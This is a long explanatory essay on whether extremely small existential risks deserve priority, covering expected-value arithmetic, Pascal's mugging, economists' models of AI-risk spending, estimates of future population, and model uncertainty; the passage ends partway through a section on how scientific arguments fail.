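# Does a 10^-18 Chance of Existential Catastrophe Deserve Priority? Expected Value, Tiny Probabilities, Climate Change and AI

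## What does it mean to ask whether a 10^-18 risk deserves priority?

An existential catastrophe is an event that drives humanity extinct or permanently and drastically destroys its potential. An existential risk is the chance of such an event over a stated period. Philosophers and charity researchers disagree about how much money and effort these risks should get compared with familiar problems such as malaria and poverty. One well-known argument relies on multiplying how bad the catastrophe would be by how likely it is. The loss would be so large that the product can stay large even when the probability is minute, so a risk of one in a billion billion, or 10^-18, can seem to outrank diseases that are killing people now.

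The figure 10^-18 is a test value, useful because it is absurdly small. It is nobody's estimate of a particular danger.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its present meaning. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential risks*, used it for risks that are both global and terminal. Genocide is terminal but local. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* records that ten years later he reworded the definition so that only *premature* extinction counts. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains that the word is needed because humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only when the universe runs down, and extinction then would not be a catastrophe in any sense that bears on a decision.

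In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) counts three outcomes as existential catastrophes: extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which nobody recovers, and a dystopia that nobody can escape. Greaves gives examples that don't involve extinction. A nuclear war or pandemic might leave a small population at subsistence level that never regains advanced technology. A totalitarian government might take permanent control of the world. Extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support without making extinction come any sooner. The chance that climate change or AI kills everyone is therefore only part of the existential risk that each poses.

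A catastrophe counts as existential only if its harm is permanent, so people living just after a worldwide dictatorship took over could not be sure that one had happened, because the dictatorship might not last. People also disagree about how bad extinction would be. It is enormously bad if the goodness of a world is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives in it, but this is less clear on some rival views.

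### Pathways and priority

A pathway is a stated chain of causes that leads from present conditions to the catastrophe. For example, an asteroid on a known kind of orbit hits the Earth, dust darkens the sky, and harvests fail. Without the requirement of a pathway, almost anything carries some chance of ending the world. Greaves imagines helping a stranger across the road. The small delay changes who meets whom and which children are born, and a century later one of their descendants sets up a permanent tyranny. Nobody can rule this out, but refusing to help might lead to the same result through events that are just as hard to foresee, so the bare possibility gives no reason to act either way. A pathway gives some reason to think that one action raises the danger and another lowers it.

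A risk deserves priority if the next unit of money or effort should go to reducing it ahead of other uses, which is a stronger claim than that the risk is important. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. Someone who says that a risk has priority is saying that the next $5,000 should go to reducing that risk rather than to bed nets. Someone can believe that a danger is real and terrible and still think the nets should get the money.

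### Expected value

Such comparisons use expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If a $1,000 bicycle has a 5% chance of being stolen this year, the expected loss is 0.05 × $1,000, or $50. A lock that halves the chance of theft saves an expected $25, so it is worth buying at $15 but not at $40. The $50 is the average loss over a great many such bicycles, not the amount any one owner would lose.

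The argument for attending to tiny existential risks uses the same calculation, but replaces the $1,000 bicycle with the whole future of humanity and the 5% with something like 10^-18.

### How small is 10^-18?

A probability of 10^-18 is roughly the chance that a fair coin lands heads 60 times in a row. Someone who flipped one set of 60 every minute would need about two trillion years, on average, to get a set that was all heads. It is also roughly the chance of correctly guessing which second someone has picked from a span of 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe.

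Winning the American Powerball jackpot twice in a row is about a hundred times likelier than an event with a 10^-18 chance. In *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), Scott Alexander puts the chance of one win at roughly 10^-8, which makes the chance of two in a row about 10^-16. He also puts a person's chance of being hit by a meteorite in any given second at about 10^-16, so the chance of being hit in a particular hundredth of a second is roughly 10^-18.

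### Three numbers under one name

When somebody says that "the probability is tiny", the phrase can refer to any of three quantities.

Baseline risk is the probability that the catastrophe happens if nobody does anything more about it. For the bicycle it was 5% a year.

Risk reduction is the amount by which an action lowers the baseline risk. Thorstad distinguishes relative from absolute reductions. A 20% *relative* reduction takes a risk of 10% down to 8%, while a 20% *absolute* reduction takes a risk of 30% down to 10%. The two measures differ vastly when the risk is small. Halving a 10^-18 risk is a 50% relative reduction but an absolute reduction of 5 × 10^-19.

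The difference-making probability is the chance that a given action prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. If the action can only help, this equals the absolute reduction it brings about. If it can also backfire, the net reduction is the chance that it prevents the catastrophe minus the chance that it causes one. A separate term is useful because people usually estimate the reduction for a large programme and then ask what one donor or researcher adds to it.

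In both of the following invented cases, a programme removes a tenth of the risk. One person contributes a hundred-thousandth of the programme and is credited with the same share of its effect.

| | Substantial risk | Test value |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk, per century | 10^-2 | 10^-18 |
| Absolute reduction by the whole programme | 10^-3 | 10^-19 |
| One person's difference-making probability | 10^-8 | 10^-24 |

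If the baseline risk is 10^-18, the other two numbers can be at most 10^-18, because nobody can remove more risk than there is. But one person's chance of making the difference can be very small even when the baseline risk is large, as in the first column.

These probabilities are meaningless without a time span. If a risk has the same probability r in every period, the chance that the catastrophe happens at least once in N periods is 1 − (1 − r)^N. A risk of 1% per century comes to about 63% over a hundred centuries. A risk of 10^-18 per year comes to about 10^-16 per century, and to about one in a billion over a billion years. If humanity has a billion years ahead of it, a 10^-18 risk per year is therefore about a billion times larger than a 10^-18 risk *ever*.

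Thorstad shows that a tiny cut in cumulative risk can require a very large cut in the risk per century. Bostrom had argued that cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8, would be worth a hundred million lives in expectation. The calculation works only if this is a cut in the risk over the entire future, which in Bostrom's example lasts a billion years. For humanity to have a 10^-8 chance of surviving that long under a constant risk, the risk per century has to fall to around two in a million. Many people who make such arguments put the present century's risk at 15 to 20%. From that level, the risk per century would have to fall roughly a hundred-thousandfold and stay there for ten million centuries.

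### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

The best-known objection to prioritizing tiny probabilities is named after Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician. Pascal argued that a person should live as though God exists, because the possible gain is infinite and the stake is finite. The size of the probability doesn't matter, since any chance above zero, multiplied by infinity, is infinite. A standard reply is that other gods might also offer infinite rewards, and no calculation can rank one infinity above another.

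In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, replaced the infinite stakes of Pascal's Wager with finite ones. He imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are a notation for numbers too large to write out, and each added arrow makes the number much larger. With two arrows, 3^^3 is 7,625,597,484,987. With three, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with that many layers.

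Yudkowsky was worried about Solomonoff induction, a formal rule for assigning probabilities. It gives a hypothesis a starting probability of 2^-k, where k is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. Hypotheses that need long programs therefore start out very improbable, but "3^^^^3" can be specified by a short one. Including that number in the threat lowers its probability by only a few bits while increasing the number of victims by a vastly larger factor, so the expected harm is still enormous. Rival possibilities cancelled out in the case of infinities, but finite quantities need not cancel exactly, and any small imbalance multiplied by 3^^^^3 would outweigh everything else. Yudkowsky thought that a person would laugh the stranger off, but feared that an AI built to follow the rule would not. He said that he had no satisfactory solution.

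Bostrom (2009) retold the story in *Pascal's mugging* as a dialogue between Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger first offers to repay the contents of the wallet many times over. Pascal gives him a 1-in-1,000 chance of being honest, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents. Pascal answers that a bigger promise is less believable. The mugger then claims magical powers and asks how likely it is that he has them and would keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10^-16. The wallet is worth one happy day, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) happy days in return. The expected return is 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

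If Pascal had said 10^-18, the mugger would only have needed to promise a hundred times as much. Pascal is vulnerable because he fixes his probability before he hears the offer, and so gives up the sensible reply he made earlier.

The label *Pascal's mugging* fits only when the stakes are enormous and the probability is minute. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term, people misapply it to anything with high stakes, whatever the odds.

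### How the complaint reached AI

Several writers had turned this objection on AI before it reached the wider press. *Nick Szabo: Beware Pascal's Scams* relays Szabo's version, which he aimed at people who expect a sudden transformation by machine intelligence. He argued that a low probability estimate in real life usually reflects poor evidence, whereas a lottery has well-defined odds. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, rejected the argument that the goal of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, was so important that even an infinitesimal chance of success made it the best charity. Karnofsky (2016) recalls that most of the MIRI supporters he came across made this argument.

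A larger audience heard about it in August 2015 from Dylan Matthews, a journalist at Vox. He had attended a conference of effective altruists, people who try to work out with evidence and calculation how to do the most good. NextBillion's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015) reprints the opening of his article, which places the event on a Google campus in Mountain View. Attendees told him that even a very, very small chance of reducing AI risk beats work on global poverty, because 10^52 future people might depend on it. Matthews replied, in a passage that the blog post *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021) preserves, that the same logic would defend just about anything. Suppose a wizard asks for $10 to cast a spell that will save humanity, and you give him a chance of 10^-19. You should pay, since you save an expected 10^32 lives. (His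 figures actually multiply to 10^33, and it is telling that nobody's view of the wizard depends on the missing factor of ten.)

Matthews also asked what a $1,000 donation to MIRI would do. It might lower the chance that AI kills everyone by 10^-17, which would make it an excellent gift, or by 10^-66, which would make it worthless, and he doubted that anyone could tell which. Both figures are difference-making probabilities, not estimates of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. A reader who confuses the two will think Matthews called the danger itself negligible.

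Alexander answered that nobody should use 10^-66 as the probability of such a thing. He calculated that even a combination of a tornado, a meteorite, a terrorist bomb, a tied election between two named candidates and two lottery wins has a higher probability, 10^-65. Ryan Carey (2015), in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, added that MIRI had disowned the mugging argument years before and that the case for AI safety does not need it. He quoted an estimate that one volunteer on a US presidential campaign has between a 1-in-100,000 and a 1-in-10-million chance of swinging the result, and nobody calls campaigning a mugging. Carey thought uncertainty about AI was a reason to assign middling probabilities, not minute ones.

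That last step is too hasty when applied to a single donation. One commenter under Carey's post pointed out that nobody thinks a $1,000 gift has close to a 50% chance of saving the world, and that Matthews had been asking how low the odds could reasonably be. The commenter had also heard the same argument at the conference, so Matthews did not invent it. Still, Carey and Alexander make a fair case that AI is a poor example of a tiny risk, though they leave open what to do about a risk that really is tiny.

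The question contains four smaller ones, which people can answer differently. The first is how large the expected loss from a 10^-18 risk is under various assumptions about what is at stake. The second is whether anyone could ever have grounds for estimating the probability at 10^-18 rather than 10^-12 or 10^-30. The third is whether, if the estimate is sound and the expected loss is large, a rational person must act on it or may refuse, as most of us would refuse Pascal's mugger. For climate change and AI, people can describe pathways to catastrophe and argue about the evidence for each step, so the fourth question is how far these two risks are from 10^-18 and which has the better claim to the next dollar.

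## What does expected value say about a risk of 10^-18?

The expected value of removing a 10^-18 risk of extinction depends on whose lives count. If only people alive today count, it is about 8 cents. If everyone who might live in the future also counts, it could be billions of dollars or still less than a dollar, depending mostly on how long humanity is likely to last.

### People alive today

About 8.2 billion people are alive. If an event with a probability of 10^-18 would kill them all, the expected number of deaths is 8.2 × 10^9 × 10^-18, or about 8 billionths of one death.

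Governments price such quantities with the *value of a statistical life*, which they estimate from what people will pay for a small cut in their own risk of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. US agencies routinely use about $10 million or more, according to the economist Charles Jones (2025) in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* At $10 million per life, 8 billionths of a death comes to 8 cents. An American figure is generous for the whole world, since most people have less money to spend on safety, and a lower figure would give less than 8 cents.

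The same calculation gives the smallest risk that would justify a large budget. If each life is valued at $10 million, 8.2 billion lives are worth $8.2 × 10^16. A programme that costs $1 billion and removes a risk entirely breaks even when the risk is 10^9 ÷ (8.2 × 10^16) = 1.2 × 10^-8, or about one in 80 million. This threshold is 12 billion times larger than 10^-18.

Breaking even doesn't give a programme priority, because the money might do more good elsewhere. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) estimate that bed nets save a life for around $4,000, and assume that this rate would hold even if donors spent very large amounts on nets. At that rate, a billion dollars' worth of nets would save 250,000 people. To match that, the extinction programme has to cut the risk by 3 × 10^-5, or about one in 33,000. A programme that cuts the risk by between one in 80 million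 and one in 33,000 would be good value by US government standards but a worse buy than nets.

### What economists conclude about larger risks

Economists who apply this method to real dangers get very large answers, because they start with risks of around 1%.

Jones models a typical person who divides income between consumption and reducing a one-off risk that AI kills everyone ten years from now. In his baseline case, the risk is 1% without any safety spending. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and a full year's GDP would remove a quarter. The model gives no weight to future generations. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The figure is so high because avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to someone who values their life at $10 million, which is more than US GDP per person, about $85,000.

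Nobody knows the right inputs, so Jones also ran ten million simulations that drew them at random from wide ranges, with the risk between 0 and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero. He compares his results with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the US gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of the people it threatened. The comparison is loose because, as he admits, there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

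The runs with no spending are the ones that matter for a tiny risk. In Jones's model it is worth spending something only if

ξ × T × WTP > 1

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years before the danger arrives, and WTP (willingness to pay) is the value of the lives that the removable risk threatens, as a fraction of a year's GDP. The left side is roughly what the first dollar of safety spending returns. In the baseline it is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, so the first dollar returns $3. If the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the first dollar returns 30 cents and the best policy is to spend nothing. At 10^-18 it returns less than a quadrillionth of a dollar.

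This doesn't show that a 0.1% risk of extinction is unimportant, because Jones assumes that safety is very expensive. Removing that risk would be worth $10,000 to each person, so a cheap way of doing it would be worthwhile. But the whole world should pay only 8 cents to remove a 10^-18 risk, which is less than any safety programme costs.

Shulman and Thornley make this calculation for the US government in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Relying mostly on Ord's estimates, they put the chance of one from nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI at about 1.85% over the next decade. They estimate that a package of measures including prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and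 they assume it would cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

A catastrophe on that scale would kill at least five in every nine people, so the cut saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. Shulman and Thornley value those lives cautiously, using the US Department of Transportation's lowest figure of $7 million per life and treating the whole benefit as arriving ten years later, discounted at 7% a year. The benefit is still $646 billion. If the package cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which they consider more realistic, the benefits are over five times the cost. That rises to over 20 times with the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate.

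The weak point is the 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk, which Shulman and Thornley don't derive from anything. They ask the reader to imagine a vast number of worlds like ours and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. They call this a low bar, and it may be. By their cautious estimate, the package breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. That is roughly 600 trillion times 10^-18, so their argument doesn't apply to a risk that small, except to show how far it falls short of that threshold.

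Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, took up the same question in a May 2026 lecture, which the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). He relies on Jones for how much societies should spend. (He gives Jones's baseline result as above 8% of GDP, but that figure is the average of the simulations.) Leigh focuses on why they spend so little. A country that makes its laboratories safer pays the full cost, while most of the benefit goes to foreigners and people not yet born, so each government has a reason to wait for the others to act.

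### Adding future generations

Leigh thinks that extinction differs in kind from other disasters, and he uses a standard formula to explain why:

W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) u(c_t) S_t dt

This formula adds up the wellbeing u that people get from consumption c at each time t, and E denotes the expected value. S_t is 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. A war or a depression lowers consumption for a while, but extinction sets S_t to 0 permanently, so no later wellbeing counts towards the sum.

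The size of that loss depends heavily on the discount rate, ρ, which reduces the value of a benefit more the later it arrives. If every year is equally good and the rate is 5%, all future years together are worth only 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 years. Eliminating a 10^-18 risk would still be worth cents. Leigh objects that a 5% rate makes the life of Christopher Columbus worth more than the lives of all 8 billion people alive today. Few people would accept that, and Greaves and MacAskill count future lives without any discount.

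The expected value also depends on whether we count people who will never exist if humanity dies out. On a *person-affecting* view, an outcome is better only if it is better for somebody who lives, so nobody loses anything by never being born, and the sum stays at 8 cents. On the *total* view, each extra happy life makes the world better. All the figures below are based on the total view.

Bostrom's most cautious estimate, from a 2013 paper, is 10^16 future lives. He assumes that a billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, each living for a century. Thorstad disputes that this is cautious, because humanity may well die out sooner and the population may well fall below a billion. In the 2013 paper, Bostrom also gave a figure of 10^52 lives for a civilisation that spreads through space and runs conscious minds on computers.

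Greaves and MacAskill expect about 10^14 more lives if humanity stays on Earth for as long as a typical mammal species survives. Settling the Solar System raises this to 10^27, and filling the Milky Way with digital minds raises it to 10^45. They point out that the largest scenario a person takes at all seriously determines the expected number of lives. Someone who gives a 0.01% chance to biological humans filling the Milky Way, a future of 10^36 lives, must expect at least 10^32 lives, whatever they think of the other scenarios.

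They conclude that any reasonable estimate is at least 10^24. They also give a low estimate of 10^18 and a restricted estimate of 10^14 for readers who distrust speculation about space. Their scenarios come from the researcher Toby Newberry. In *How many lives does the future hold?* (2021), he expects about 10^30 lives, and about 10^28 even if he is extremely pessimistic about space settlement. He gets these figures from a model in which readers can enter their own probabilities.

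Here is what it would be worth to remove a 10^-18 risk of extinction if humanity would otherwise go on to have each of these futures:

| Lives at stake | Source | Expected lives saved | Value at $10 million a life | Cost of saving as many with bed nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.2 × 10^9 | People alive now | 8 × 10^-9 | 8 cents | 0.003 cents |
| 10^14 | Greaves and MacAskill, restricted | 0.0001 | $1,000 | 40 cents |
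| 10^16 | Bostrom, Earth only | 0.01 | $100,000 | $40 |
| 10^18 | Greaves and MacAskill, low | 1 | $10 million | $4,000 |
| 10^24 | Greaves and MacAskill, main | 1 million | $10 trillion | $4 billion |
| 10^52 | Bostrom, digital minds in space | 10^34 | $10^41 | $4 × 10^37 |

The last column shows the most anyone should pay to remove the risk if they could buy bed nets instead. For a 10^-18 risk, that is less than the price of a cup of coffee on the restricted estimate and $4 billion on the main estimate. The difference comes entirely from how many people might live if humanity survives.

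Bostrom drew a stronger conclusion from the bottom row. He gave the figure of 10^52 lives a 1% chance of being right and said that cutting existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point" would then be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives. A billionth of a billionth is 10^-18, and that fraction of a percentage point is 10^-20. One percent of 10^52 is 10^50, so the cut saves 10^50 × 10^-20 = 10^30 lives in expectation. But a hundred billion times a billion is only 10^20. Bostrom therefore understated his result by a factor of ten billion, though the error doesn't change his conclusion.

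Figures like these can depend on a second tiny probability. For example, a one-in-a-trillion chance of a Milky Way with 10^36 people gives 10^24 expected lives. Removing a 10^-18 risk would then have only a 10^-30 chance of leading to that population. Greaves and MacAskill give the lower estimates because they understand the worry that their case might rest on tiny credences in speculative scenarios. Their case also doesn't require risks as small as 10^-18. For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance of catastrophe this century and calculate that $100 of well-aimed spending reduces it by 10^-12, which would save an expected 100 lives even on the restricted estimate.

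The post *strong longtermism is simply correct* uses the same arithmetic to argue that disputing the size of the future is pointless. Someone who gives a future of 10^56 people a one-in-10^16 chance still expects 10^40 people, so removing a 10^-18 risk would save an expected 10^22 lives. To bring that below one life, a doubter would have to put the probability of the large future below 10^-38, and most people would feel uneasy being that certain of anything.

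Shulman and Thornley think this is a reason for governments not to use the longtermist argument. A government that accepted it would have to demand huge sacrifices from living people for minuscule reductions in risk. It might pay scientists large salaries to stop working on technologies that are only very slightly dangerous, or build underground colonies whose residents never leave. No democracy would keep such a government in office. This is a good objection to the policy, but it doesn't show that the expected value calculation is wrong.

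### How long can a risky future last?

Humanity will still face all its other risks if it escapes the 10^-18 one, so the table's assumption that escaping this one risk would secure humanity's whole future is questionable.

Thorstad (2022) shows how much this matters in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, using a simple model he credits to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. The model assumes that every century of human existence has the same value, v, that the total risk of human extinction, r, is the same in every century, and that nothing of value happens after extinction.

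Suppose that humanity gets through the present century. It then has one century of value for certain, another with probability 1 − r, a third with probability (1 − r)^2, and so on. The sum is

v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)^2 v + … = v/r

The chance of surviving this century is 1 − r, so the future is worth (1 − r) × v/r. Suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by an absolute amount d and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises to 1 − r + d, so the value of the future rises by d × v/r, which is the value of d/r centuries.

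Ord puts the total risk for the coming century at one in six. If the risk stays at that level, humanity can expect v/r = 6 centuries of value after this one, if it survives this one. Reducing this century's risk by 10^-18 is therefore worth 6 × 10^-18 centuries, or about 19 nanoseconds of human civilisation. If 10 billion people live in each century, that comes to 60 billionths of a life, or 60 cents at $10 million a life, compared with 8 cents before counting the future.

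The case for preventing extinction gets weaker as the world gets more dangerous, because saving someone's life today does them less good if something else is likely to kill them tomorrow. Thorstad is arguing against people who believe both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it has astronomical value. In this model, halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether the risk started at 20% or 2%, and even eliminating it is worth no more than one century.

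If 10^-18 per century were the only risk humanity ever faced, d and r would be equal, and removing this century's risk would be worth a full century, or ten billion lives. But humanity would have to last 10^18 centuries on average, ten million times longer than there will be stars. The model breaks down there, but it still shows that a tiny risk deserves the most attention in a world that is otherwise almost perfectly safe.

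Later centuries might also be better or more crowded than this one. Thorstad lets the value of a century grow in proportion to its distance from the present, and then to the square of that distance. With a risk of one in six per century, a 10^-18 cut is worth about $3.60 in the first case and $40 in the second. Growth can't add much because humanity is unlikely to survive long enough to benefit from it.

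Background risk can also change whether a real proposal is cost-effective. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost per year of life saved if $250 billion of spending cut the risk of extinction from pandemics by 1%. With the lowest of their three estimates of that risk, the cost was between $31 and $1,600. When Thorstad redid the calculation with a total risk of 20% per century from all causes, the cost rose to between $12,500 and $625,000, compared with about $100 for bed nets and similar programmes. With a total risk of 1% per century, the cost barely changed from the original estimate.

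### The time of perils

People who think that existential risk is both high and overwhelmingly important reply that it won't stay high. On this view, which the astronomer Carl Sagan made famous, humanity has just acquired the power to destroy itself and hasn't yet learned to control that power. If humanity gets through this *time of perils*, the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there, so surviving the present century could lead to a future of millions of centuries.

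Thorstad adds this to the model by supposing that the risk is r for N centuries and then drops to a lower level, r_l. The value of cutting the present century's risk by a fraction f is

f v [1 − (1 − r)^N] + r (1 − r)^(N−1) f V_safe

where V_safe is the value of a world that has reached safety, v(1 − r_l)/r_l. The first term is the benefit during the dangerous period, and it can't exceed one century's value. The second is the benefit of being more likely to reach safety, and it can be enormous if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low.

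Suppose the risk is one in six per century for two centuries and then falls to one in ten million per century, at which point humanity would last about a billion more years on average. With 10 billion lives per century, a 10^-18 cut in the risk now saves about 0.08 lives in expectation, worth roughly $830,000. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries instead of two, the figure falls to about $130, because humanity almost certainly won't reach safety whatever anyone does this century. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. It makes sense for the first to spend a lot on surviving, but the second is very unlikely to survive and would do better to enjoy the time that is left.

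The time of perils hypothesis therefore gives a 10^-18 risk far more weight, but only if there is good reason to expect such a large and lasting fall in danger. In *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper, Thorstad examines the reasons people have given and finds them weak.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Ord suggests that humanity as a whole could acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that they say little about how this would happen, or why it would cut the risk by a factor of thousands. On unity, he argues that a world government would care about everyone instead of one country's citizens, but China and India each already contain more than 15% of the world's people. Unification would multiply the number of people either government cares about by less than seven, and the argument requires a much bigger change. He also doubts that voters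 would put up with a government much more patient than they are.

The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues more precisely that it makes sense for a society to spend a larger share of its income on safety as it gets richer, because extra consumption adds less to people's lives and they have more to lose from a disaster. Some economists think that pollution follows this pattern, rising with wealth before it falls. Aschenbrenner shows that, on certain assumptions, existential risk would also rise and then fall towards zero.

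Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but he has two main objections. First, consumption causes the risk in Aschenbrenner's model, but people who fear extinction mostly fear new technology, and safety technology can itself be dangerous. A system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also steer one towards it. Second, the model assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, but Leigh's lecture explains why they probably won't.

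These are good reasons to doubt that the danger will pass soon, but they don't make it nearly certain that it won't. Even a small chance that it will pass greatly raises the expected value. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the risk will stay at one in six forever and gives a 1% chance to the two-century time of perils described above. A 10^-18 cut in risk is then worth about $8,300 to them, almost all of it from the 1%. To bring the value back down to 60 cents, Thorstad would have to persuade them that the optimistic story is extremely improbable, not just unlikely.

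Some people expect advanced AI to end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority that can manage every other risk. *High risk, low reward* also sets this possibility aside, in a footnote, because it raises too many separate questions. That is reasonable in a paper about existential risk in general, but it leaves the paper's argument incomplete against anyone who believes that AI is both the greatest danger and the most likely way to end the others.

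### Should larger benefits be less likely?

If a small credence in a vast future can dominate the sum, it matters how small that credence should be. Vasco Grilo, a writer on effective altruism, argues that it should shrink as the future gets larger, because larger benefits should be harder to believe in. He complains that longtermists think of an enormous benefit, such as helping 10^50 simulated people, and then separately guess a probability that is only moderately small, such as 10^-10, so the expected number of people helped is still 10^40.

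Grilo makes this precise with a power law, a distribution in which very large outcomes are possible but become steadily rarer. The probability of a benefit of size B is proportional to B^−(1+α), where α determines how quickly large benefits become rare. Multiplying by B gives the contribution to expected value, which is proportional to B^−α and so shrinks as B grows. Grilo concludes that astronomical benefits contribute negligibly to expected value for any positive α.

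Grilo's conclusion holds only if α is greater than 1, and α must be well above 1 for the largest futures to be negligible. The calculation compares one exact size of benefit with another, but there are far more sizes between 10^24 and 10^25 than between 10^16 and 10^17. Adding up the contributions across each tenfold range gives a total proportional to B^(1−α). If α is 2, the range starting at 10^24 contributes a hundred million times less than the range starting at 10^16, and Grilo is right. If α is 1, every range contributes the same amount. If α is one half, the range starting at 10^24 contributes ten thousand times more than the range starting at 10^16, and the largest possible futures dominate the total.

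Whether the probability of a payoff falls in proportion to its size depends on where the large number comes from. The argument that it does works well against Pascal's mugger, who can add zeroes to his promise at will and so gives his victim no reason to believe the larger number. It is less convincing when the estimate rests on physics. If astronomers discovered that the Milky Way has ten times as many habitable planets as they thought, the potential population would be ten times larger, but humanity's chance of settling the galaxy would be very unlikely to fall to a tenth of what it was.

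Thorstad's model gives a better reason to doubt large futures, since humanity has to survive long enough to have one. If the risk per century, r, is constant and known, the chance of lasting another N centuries is (1 − r)^N. This falls faster than any power law as N grows, so very long futures add almost nothing to the expected value.

Nobody knows r. Suppose someone considers every value between 0 and 100% equally likely. The probability they give to humanity lasting N more centuries is then 1/(N + 1), a power law with α = 1, which is the borderline case. Each tenfold increase in the length of the future adds the same amount to the sum. If the sum stops when the stars burn out, after about 10^11 centuries, the average value of 1/r is about 25. A 10^-18 cut is then worth 25 × 10^-18 centuries, or about $2.50.

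So even if we know nothing about the level of future risk, eliminating a 10^-18 danger is worth only a few dollars, at least if the population stays at its present size. The value rises into the millions only if we assign some definite probability to a future that is almost perfectly safe. For example, a 1% credence that the risk will be 10^-11 per century from now on raises the value to $100 million.

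## Can anyone know that a risk is as small as 10^-18?

A fair coin has about a 10^-18 chance of landing heads 60 times in a row. But some coins have two heads. If one in a billion ordinary-looking coins has two heads, the chance that a coin from somebody's pocket lands heads 60 times in a row is about 10^-9, a billion times higher. The calculation for the fair coin is correct, but it assumes that the coin is fair, and almost all of the chance of 60 heads comes from the small chance that it isn't.

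Any estimate that the risk of a catastrophe is 10^-18 comes from an argument, and that argument might be wrong. This problem is usually called *model uncertainty*.

### Adding the chance of a mistake

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for it. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens, and let A mean that the argument for its improbability is sound. The laws of probability give

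P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true. A safety report supplies only P(X|A). To get from there to P(X), we also need the chance that the argument is flawed and the chance of catastrophe if it is.

Suppose an argument puts a risk at 10^-18. It looks solid, so we give it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and we think the catastrophe would be a one-in-a-million event even then. The total is

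P(X) = 10^-18 × 0.999 + 10^-6 × 0.001 ≈ 10^-9

Nearly all of this total comes from the second term, so a calculation that gave 10^-30 would still leave the total at 10^-9. To justify 10^-18, someone would have to reduce the chance of a flaw in the argument to one in a trillion, or show that the catastrophe has only a 10^-15 chance of happening even if the argument is flawed.

If a life is valued at $10 million, the people alive today should pay 8 cents to remove a 10^-18 risk but $82 million to remove a 10^-9 risk. However, the $82 million may buy little more than a better check of the argument, because nobody knows whether the argument has a flaw or where it would be.

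Ord and colleagues argue that if an estimate like 10^-18 is flawed, the true risk is more likely to be higher than lower, because almost any other value is higher. Scott Alexander made a similar argument in a 2010 post, *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*. Suppose a forecasting model gives the incumbent in an election 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning. If the model has a bug, our best guess should move back towards what it was before anyone ran the model, perhaps 50%. If a madman said that an angel had told him the same figure, nobody would accept it on the grounds that it was as likely to be too low as too high.

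A second argument helps if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. If four completely independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that all four are flawed is 10^-12, which would bring the total in the example down to about 10^-18. But arguments about the same danger usually share some assumptions.

Ord and colleagues admit that their own paper might be wrong. But even someone who is 90% sure that we should take safety reports at face value has to account for the 10% chance that we shouldn't. In the example, that person's estimate of the risk is 0.1 × 10^-9, or 10^-10, which is still a hundred million times the original figure of 10^-18.

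### How often scientific arguments fail

An argument can fail because somebody miscalculates, because the model leaves out something important, or because the background theory is wrong. Ord and colleagues collect evidence on all three.

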